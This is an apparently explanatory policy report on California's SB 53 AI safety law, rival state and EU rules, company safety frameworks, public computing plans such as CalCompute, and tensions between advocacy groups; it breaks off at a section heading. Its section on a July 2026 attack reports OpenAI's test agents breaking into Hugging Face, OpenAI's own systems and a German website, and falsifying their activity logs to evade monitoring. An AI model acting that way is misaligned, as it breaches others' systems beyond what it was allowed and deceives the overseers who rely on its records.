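When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

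SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

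### What legislators removed in September 2025

Most supporters had endorsed a stronger bill than this. The version analyzed in July in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models and, with the committee's amendments, to hire auditors from 2030. Wiener narrowed the bill in early September to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee warned in its September analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so its list of supporters is better evidence of support for the summer version than for the law California enacted.

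| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Unreleased models | Safety protocol before training starts | Company publishes its risk assessments | Company sends summaries to the state in confidence |
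| Shutdown capability | Required | Company discloses whether it has one | No specific duty |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine fell more as a share of revenue than in dollars because the revenue threshold rose at the same time. In the summer version, the smallest company with the full duties had annual revenue of $100 million and faced a maximum fine of 10% of that. The smallest such company now has revenue of $500 million and faces a maximum of 0.2%, a share 50 times smaller. That $1 million is about 17.5 hours of the company's revenue, and it would be about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year (an invented figure). A company could be fined more than once for several violations, but it is unclear how a court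 would count, for example, a month of tests without the monitoring that the company had promised in its framework.

Companies now send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal assessments, normally every three months, but the public cannot obtain them. That matters because a model may be most dangerous before release, when the developer has not yet added all its safeguards.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July version included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a loss of control that damaged property. The enacted law counts theft of the weights only if somebody dies or is injured, and a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or damage that reaches the level of a catastrophe. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer now has to report it only if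 the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Incident reports used to go to the attorney general, who can take a company to court. They now go to the emergency office, which can choose whether to pass them on. But another change made the rules stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50.

### New York and the European Union

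New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out tougher. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, but it did not require a report on each released model. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, said Governor Kathy Hochul might negotiate amendments to bring the Act closer to SB 53. Closer alignment would weaken the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

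Hochul did this in December 2025. The amended Act keeps the 72-hour deadline but cuts the fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there are no results yet.

The European Union's rules rely less on publication. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to meet the AI Act's duties on serious risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that follow the Code send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office. CPO Magazine calls California's law stronger on this point because it requires companies to publish their plans.

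But a regulator that receives a full document in private can learn more than the public can from a redacted one. The AI Office can also ask questions, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Code also calls for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

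The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. AI ethics advocates and copyright holders had both wanted this disclosure.

### What companies have published

Frameworks are the most visible result of SB 53, but it is hard to know how far the law is responsible for them. Anthropic told legislators that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. The sponsors used this to argue for the bill. In their August 2025 letter, Encode AI (2025) and the other signatories called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". So the main change in January 2026 was that a company could be fined for breaking promises it had previously been free to drop.

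The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures voluntary disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how openly they describe a model's development, the model itself and its use after release. The letter to legislators noted that parts of SB 53 mirror the index.

In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall probably overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because the researchers changed the indicators and added several companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release, and SB 53 requires little disclosure about any of these. The scores also date from before the law took effect, so they cannot show whether it has worked.

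The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, one of the groups that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a decision on the allegation.

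Whoever was right, the dispute was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written itself. A company in that position can avoid another dispute by behaving more carefully or by writing less demanding rules for itself.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy. The Preparedness Framework, unlike the newer document, commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. It also commits OpenAI to working with outsiders on testing, whereas the newer document says that the company "may solicit and obtain input". Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group decides whether a model has become dangerous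 and whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Governance Framework does not give the group that responsibility, and mainly covers models that OpenAI has released.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some work on its Astra model this summer when Astra approached the critical level for cybersecurity. So the stronger policy still seems to affect what the company does. But if OpenAI broke that policy now, it could argue that SB 53's penalty for ignoring a framework covers only the weaker document. The attorney general would probably have to prove that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices, which is harder than showing that it broke a rule.

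The new framework appeared three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, but no public evidence shows that the allegation prompted it. OpenAI may have had a more innocent reason, since a company might want one stable document for regulators and another that its safety staff can revise quickly. Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its safety policy. But OpenAI has made little use of that flexibility. Although it said it would review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, by September 2026 it had not updated the document for 17 months. The framework still contained no specific safeguards for models at the critical level, so OpenAI had to work them out while developing such a model.

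### The attack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first big test of incident reporting under California's SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under the law, Mission Local reported. OpenAI had disclosed the attack though no law required it to. SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

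The attack would probably have counted under the July 2025 text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception to escape monitoring. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception. Before the September amendments, nobody would have had to show that the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe.

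A reporting duty would still have been of little use if the report came too late. OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, and the company resumed testing on 7 July after a server crash. If the law had treated the June activity as an incident, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required a report by 30 June, a week before testing resumed. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed the company to wait until 12 July, five days after testing resumed. The state would also have needed someone who could recognise what the report meant, which OpenAI's own staff had failed to do in May.

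Because OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose, the public learned only what the company chose to share. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint says the company refused to describe all the incidents it knew about, even after he subpoenaed it.

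Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill required safeguards before training, so it would at least have applied at the right stage, while much of SB 53 applies when a company releases a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said, more cautiously, that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. An auditor might have noticed that the monitoring system was not running on these tests. But auditors who visit once a year can miss a problem that lasts two months, so SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack.

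The lack of reports does not prove that companies are following SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The first official summary of incidents, due at the beginning of 2027, will combine the reports and leave out companies' names.

### Who can use the information

Disclosure changes a company's conduct only if someone reads the information and can impose consequences for what it reveals. Few customers will read a long framework before choosing a chatbot, but watchdogs and journalists do read them. The charges against OpenAI's two frameworks came from people who had compared the texts closely. Such readers can find a weak promise or a contradiction between documents, but they usually can't tell whether a company keeps its promises.

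Employees can see whether a developer follows its published framework, and if it doesn't, they have a violation to report. Publication therefore makes whistleblower protection more useful, although a vague framework gives employees less to report.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries but cannot order a company to stop a test. The attorney general can sue, although a company's own summary is unlikely to contain the best evidence against it. The leaders of the expert group welcomed the law as a step towards "trust but verify" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). But legislators had removed the audits, so verification now depends mostly on whistleblowers and investigators.

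The tobacco comparison shows the same weakness. Leaks and lawsuits exposed much of what the cigarette companies knew, and lawyers could demand original documents. SB 53 gives the public summaries that the company writes and may redact. These summaries are better than no disclosure, and they prevent a company from later claiming that it never considered a risk, but they fall far short of access to the company's files.

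A state can later use a developer's published promises against it in court. California Attorney General Bonta's complaint over the Hugging Face attack contrasts OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with what happened, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But he sued under laws that apply to any business, and California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Bonta's office has said it is also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

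The same legal risk can make companies promise less. Suppose one company commits in its framework to monitoring every cybersecurity test, and another commits to monitoring tests "where appropriate". Both then run the same kind of test without monitoring. The first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second can argue that it complied. If the state penalises only the first, lawyers at both companies will recommend the second wording next time, and the public will have less information than before.

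SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a company to explain any material change to its framework. This makes it visible when a company weakens its commitments, and embarrassment may sometimes prevent it from doing so. The requirement does not help if the first version was vague. A minimum standard for every framework would be more reliable, because a company could not escape a duty by leaving it out. Newsom's veto and the September amendments had moved California away from that approach.

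### Companies' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to the September version in a joint letter. They were most concerned about keeping sensitive information secret. They argued that confidential summaries of a model's dangers would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and that the Office of Emergency Services would become a target. They also thought companies should not have to justify each redaction and should be exempt from disclosing trade secrets and security information.

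The risk of theft is a good reason to keep technical details out of the summaries. SB 53 already exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials who need them. The argument about redactions is weaker. If companies never had to explain their redactions, nobody could tell whether they had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. The law requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years. This lets an investigator check the redactions without making the secret public.

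The trade groups also objected that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise them. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A company can also send a short first report and amend it later. A 60-day grace period would make sense for a missing web page, but it would be a poor rule for incident reports, which are meant to warn somebody quickly.

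Their best objection was that a company with little revenue can build a dangerous model, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The revenue threshold spares start-ups compliance costs but misses some risky models. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can change them.

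### Proposals since the attack

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines an incident narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its private data. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify. The agents' earlier messages to one another might not, and neither would their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, although both were warnings of the attack. But OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

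In September Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. His order of 18 September (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026) gave officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the assessors. He also asked for advice on placing assessors inside large AI companies, having them verify companies' frameworks and reports, requiring a "kill switch" and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

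California Governor Newsom's officials published their recommendations on 18 November. They want the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training as well as at release. Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

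SB 53 enforces only what companies choose to promise. State standards would address that problem, and would also take California well beyond requiring disclosure, into deciding what developers may do. None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the Legislature will decide.

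## How much computing power could the public sector provide?

A researcher who doubts a company's safety report needs computing power to check it. Developers train a large model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and they spread this work across thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, but a thorough test may run it many thousands of times.

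In 2024, Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs while Meta was aiming for 350,000. California's Senate Judiciary Committee quoted these figures from the *Washington Post* in its April 2025 analysis of SB 53. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the group is only one part of a university. But while most breakthroughs in 2014 came from universities, companies produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three. Academics often get computing power by working with technology companies' staff, which gives them a reason not to embarrass those companies. Some also told the *Post* that the imbalance in computing power pushes them towards commercially useful research.

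### Three ways to provide it

A government or public university can buy its own computers and decide who uses them. California has a network like this, CENIC AIR, which had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026. Colleges own the equipment, and specialists at the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the network operator CENIC run it for them (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026).

A government can instead give researchers time on private companies' machines, by paying for it or persuading companies to donate it. This is quicker than building a data centre, but researchers lose access when the money or the donation runs out. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had given a federal programme one million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI. That equals about 114 chips running for a year.

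The most ambitious option is a public developer that trains its own models. It needs data as well as machines, and it has to recruit skilled staff whom AI companies would pay much more. Swiss public universities, for example, trained the open model Apertus on a national supercomputer in 2025.

### CalCompute has a deadline but no money

California's SB 53 provides for a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, but the Legislature did not order anyone to build it. Senator Wiener carried CalCompute over from SB 1047, which was vetoed. It must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help users. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California.

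The consortium's report must cover the computing power California already has, the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, possible funding sources, and how to choose users and projects. It must also describe any proposed deals with technology companies. The consortium dissolves once it delivers the report, so someone else would have to build the cluster.

The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. The head of the Government Operations Agency would choose eight, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee three people such as ethicists or consumer advocates, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. AI ethics advocates and unions could therefore have substantial influence. AI safety researchers would have no reserved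 seats, though they could qualify as academics or technical experts.

None of this takes effect, and the state cannot form the consortium, until the Legislature appropriates money, which it does not appear to have done by early December 2026. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May listed five items for the Government Operations Agency, and CalCompute was not among them. The California Legislature's *CA AB111* (2026), a bill to amend the 2026 budget, added $11 million for the agency, all for other purposes.

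The report is due on 1 January 2027. The state's register of such documents, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026. Missing the deadline would probably not break the law, because the section that sets it also contains the funding condition and is not yet in force.

The law Newsom signed only planned a process for designing CalCompute, without a budget even for the design. Supporters had described a much more concrete project, which Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) called a "world-leading public option" that would ensure access for researchers, start-ups and public institutions.

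Volunteers at a nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute, but is not a state body, are trying to fill the gap by writing their own version of the report. The nonprofit asked donors for about $13,700, including $10,000 to rent computing power. Legislators may find its work useful, but they have no duty to respond to it.

California's colleges may make more progress on their own. The community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The University of California is considering a similar network, but in November it announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. Its previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would pay for 175,000 people to use ChatGPT for a year. The colleges'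 network might be good value, but it would mainly help people use AI, which takes much less computing power than developing an advanced model.

### What other governments have built

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is much further along. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for free time on government and university supercomputers, or for services that companies contribute. These companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), UCR Research Computing's guide for academics, recommends NAIRR for training jobs that need hundreds of GPUs, for unusual AI chips, and for credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

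*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used NAIRR in its first two and a half years. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a centre to run NAIRR. The money pays for coordination, a national portal and user support, not a large purchase of chips. NSF had also announced $100 million in August for state and regional computing hubs, which will work with NAIRR.

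New York's Empire AI is closer to what California's legislators had in mind. Universities and research institutes in the state share machines that their consortium owns. The UC CalCompute Coalition puts Empire AI's budget at $400 million and the budget of Britain's public AI computing programme at £300 million. The British programme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

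| | Money | Chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None so far | None | None |
| NAIRR | $35 million for operations over five years; $100 million for related hubs | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s in the initial pilot | About 900 research teams and educators across the US |
| Empire AI | $400 million | 96 H100s in its first machine | Researchers at member institutions in New York |
| British programme | £300 million | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, its largest machine | Researchers and some companies in Britain |

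The budgets cover different periods and purposes, so they are only roughly comparable. NAIRR's budget looks small because other federal budgets pay for most of its public machines and companies donate the rest. Even so, one British supercomputer has about as much computing power for AI as the whole initial American pilot.

### How far this is from a frontier model

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial NAIRR pilot could perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. It had about 29,000 GPUs of various types, together equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Meta set a target of 350,000 GPUs the same year. If those were all H100s, Meta was planning to have about 70 times the capacity of the national programme.

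SB 53's threshold for frontier developers is 10^26 operations. If the whole NAIRR pilot did nothing else, that much work would take:

10^26 ÷ (3.77 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 26.5 million seconds, or 307 days.

This assumes that every chip works at full speed all the time. If the chips averaged 40% of full speed, a more realistic figure, the run would take 767 days, or just over two years. Every other NAIRR user would have to stop work in the meantime. The machines are also in different places, without the very fast connections that a single large training run needs. The legal threshold is 10^26 operations, but the newest commercial models have probably taken several times as many, and their developers also ran many experiments before the main training run.

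A government without enough machines of its own could rent them. One H100 running at 40% of full speed would take about 92 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $184 million, less than half of Empire AI's budget. So a rich state could afford to train one model that crosses California's threshold.

The public sector could not afford to keep up with the leading companies. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 would pay for Empire AI, at $400 million, 305 times. Google planned to spend $75 billion in 2025, or about $400 million every two days. Some of that money goes to search and other services, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has about €7 billion, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition. That would cover about five or six weeks of Google's planned spending, and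 EuroHPC's machines also serve climate scientists, physicists and many others.

### What public machines can do

Public machines are much more useful for smaller models. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold. The initial NAIRR pilot could have done this training in about seven weeks at 40% of full speed, if its machines had been in one place.

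Most academic projects need far less. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team training a model to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases from a collection of more than 134 million images. Such a model might help a farmer more than a slightly better chatbot would, but a company might see too little profit in building it.

Safety researchers can also do a lot with modest computing power. NSF lists interpretability (the study of how a model produces its answers), security and trust among NAIRR's main goals. Researchers can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and look inside it for signs of deception. They can train a small model to misbehave and test whether a monitoring method catches it. Other researchers could use the same machines to test a hiring model for discrimination.

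But more chips would not let researchers look inside OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models. NAIRR's credits let researchers send questions to those models, much as a paying customer would, but not examine their weights or observe their training. A public cluster would not have let outsiders watch the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Researchers would need a right of access to a company's models and records, and public computing power would then help them use that access.

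### Why the groups wanted it

Anti-monopoly advocates want start-ups to have an alternative to renting computing power from the large cloud companies they compete with. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) argued for public alternatives so that AI is not "monopolized by already entrenched corporate players". Public computing could work for a university spin-off that needs a few dozen GPUs to test an idea. If the company succeeds and needs thousands, it will probably have to rent from the large providers, unless the public programme is much bigger than any American one so far.

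The UC CalCompute Coalition has also made a political argument. After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 and quickly turned to OpenAI, the coalition published an opinion article that blamed the concentration of computing power among three cloud providers and a few AI companies. CalCompute would be a poor remedy, because a university cluster could not stop the Pentagon from finding another willing supplier, and having more suppliers might even make that easier.

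AI safety advocates have a better case, because independent research does not require a cluster as large as Google's. Wiener presented CalCompute as a place to research the safe deployment of large models, and it would also let AI ethics researchers study the industry without asking companies for chips. All three groups could therefore support the same cluster, though they might disagree about which projects should get its limited computing time.

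### Does the money return to the same companies?

If a government pays for researchers to use private clouds, the money goes to companies whose power it may be trying to limit. In 2021, when the federal government was planning NAIRR, AI Now and Data & Society warned that relying on the large cloud companies for a public resource would strengthen those companies.

Nvidia and OpenAI donate services to NAIRR rather than simply collecting a subsidy, but their donations create a different problem. Researchers learn to use the companies' products, build projects around them and may hesitate to criticise a company whose donation they need next year. NAIRR does not depend entirely on any one of its more than 25 private-sector partners, and its public supercomputers would remain if they all left.

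Public ownership reduces dependence on cloud companies, and it may also save money. As an invented example, suppose that a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install and $5,000 a year to run, while renting the same chip costs $2 an hour. If researchers use the chip all the time, renting costs $17,520 a year, so owning it saves $12,520 a year and pays for itself in a little over three years. If they use it only half the time, renting costs $8,760 a year, and the purchase takes more than ten years to pay off, by which time the chip would be obsolete. A public cluster therefore needs steady demand, and sharing machines among many campuses, as CENIC AIR does, is a sensible way to get it.

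Owning the machines does not end dependence on Nvidia, which would sell most of the chips either way. NAIRR gives researchers access to some alternatives, including chips from Cerebras and Groq, but a programme of its size has little influence over the chip market. The critics are therefore right that public computing power can enrich dominant suppliers. Their objection is stronger against vouchers for private clouds than against a cluster that the public owns and uses heavily for years.

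### Misuse and electricity

Some AI safety advocates worry about giving more people the means to develop dangerous capabilities. Someone could use a public cluster to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, then ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The nonprofit CalCompute plans to study how to keep people from turning such models "on the public using our own platform".

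Removing safeguards usually takes much less computing power than training a model, and anybody with a credit card can rent a few GPUs. A public cluster would therefore add little to that danger if it checked its users and what they were doing. SB 53 already calls for the consortium to recommend a process for choosing users and projects. A public developer would face a harder decision about whether to publish the weights of a very capable model, because it could not take them back and screening the cluster's users would no longer help.

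A public cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about 7 megawatts of electricity, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. That is about 61 million kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly what 5,800 average American homes use. This is small for a data centre, but it would add to what companies already use, because a public cluster would not make Google or Meta close theirs.

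Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how much electricity and water data centres use. Lazo reports in *Data centers are putting new strain on California’s grid* that Shaolei Ren, a researcher who helped estimate the effects of California's data centres, said there was "almost zero information" from the centres themselves. The Legislature could require CalCompute to publish how much electricity and water it uses, which would give researchers like Ren at least one set of real measurements.

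## Where do the groups' aims conflict?

The three groups disagree about how many companies should build advanced AI and how fast they should go. A public computing cluster for universities would not settle either question, and some of the groups' other proposals would work against each other.

### More competitors or a slower race

Anti-monopoly advocates generally want more competitors, and many AI ethics advocates agree. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests keeping companies that develop general-purpose models out of related markets and examining big technology companies' mergers and partnerships more strictly. In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned that AI agents could give a few companies more power over both markets and politics.

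The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of aggressive antitrust enforcement, replies that nobody has captured this market. OpenAI leads in consumer products, Anthropic seems to have an edge with business customers, and Google and Microsoft benefit from their older businesses. But many AI safety advocates see this rivalry itself as a danger.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a race can start. A developer that cuts safety testing to release a model sooner can expect to take customers from its rivals, so they have a reason to cut their testing too. Suppose two companies can each test a model fully or rush its release. The table gives one company's payoffs, in invented units, and the other company faces the same choice.

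| | Rival tests fully | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 10 | 3 |
| Company hurries | 12 | 6 |

Hurrying yields 12 instead of 10 if the rival tests fully, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival hurries too. So both hurry and get 6, although both would have got 10 by testing fully.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated race of this kind. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This is some evidence that competition changes how much risk people accept, though a laboratory game is much simpler than an AI company. A regulator could not use this result to decide how many competitors to aim for, because a new company far behind the leaders may take more risks, and so may an older one that a dominant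 leader has left behind.

An anti-monopoly advocate can answer that companies should compete under rules that penalize carelessness. If hurrying cost an expected 4 in fines or damages, its payoffs would fall from 12 to 8 and from 6 to 2. Testing fully would then pay better in both cases, and the companies would still be competing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety. So the disagreement is partly about whether governments can put such rules in place soon enough, and people who doubt that they can have more reason to want fewer developers.

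One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggested that AI developers form a mutual insurance company, set minimum safety standards and police each other. That might slow the AI race, but it could also let established companies set the terms on which newcomers get insurance.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, and opinion articles such as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* did so. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the slow state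 offices that issue American driving licences.

The charge is plausible because many compliance costs are fixed. If a safety rule cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance. A company with $500 million would spend 2%, and a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

Size thresholds are the usual answer to this charge. A bipartisan draft in Congress uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Below that threshold, the start-up would pay nothing. A company just over it would pay 2%, which is a burden but small compared with the roughly $184 million it would cost to rent the chips for one frontier model. The threshold therefore answers most of the charge for disclosure rules.

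Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, for example, though the enormous cost of designing one probably explains this more than safety certification does.

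Licensing is harder to reconcile with competition than disclosure is, because it lets officials decide who may enter the market rather than only adding a cost. A revenue threshold also makes less sense for a licence, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a start-up built it. But requiring the start-up to get a licence could leave it without income for months while officials run their tests. A threshold based on training costs, as in SB 1047, would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also cover well-funded newcomers. Public funding for the tests would reduce the expense but wouldn't remove the delay.

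### Models that nobody can recall

Amodei has also repeatedly warned against releasing powerful models as open weights, according to the commentary newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that a company running a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it. Those safeguards do not come with a downloaded copy, and anyone can cheaply remove the ones built into the model.

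Keeping models closed only delays this problem. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. If a closed model became able to break into banks' systems in January, criminals might be able to download a comparable open model sometime between May and August. Banks would have until then to repair their systems. One reason the gap has narrowed is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale.

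People who want to disperse power can see the same irreversibility as an advantage. A company can raise the price of a closed model or cut off a customer it dislikes, but it cannot take back weights that the customer has already downloaded. In Hadshar's story about Apex, the government council depended on Apex for its economic forecasts. If the council had run an open model on its own machines, it could at least have compared Apex's forecasts with another set.

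Anti-monopoly and AI safety advocates are not neatly split on this question. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) want to govern AI on anti-monopoly principles, yet they devote a section of their article to "the false promise of open-source AI competition". One reason for doubt is that users still need chips to run a free model. Meta's target of 350,000 GPUs was more than 5,000 times what Stanford's language group had, so on similar chips Meta could run over 5,000 copies of an open model for each one at Stanford. Open weights give more people knowledge and some independence, but an organisation with far more computing power keeps most of its advantage.

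### When competitors agree to slow down

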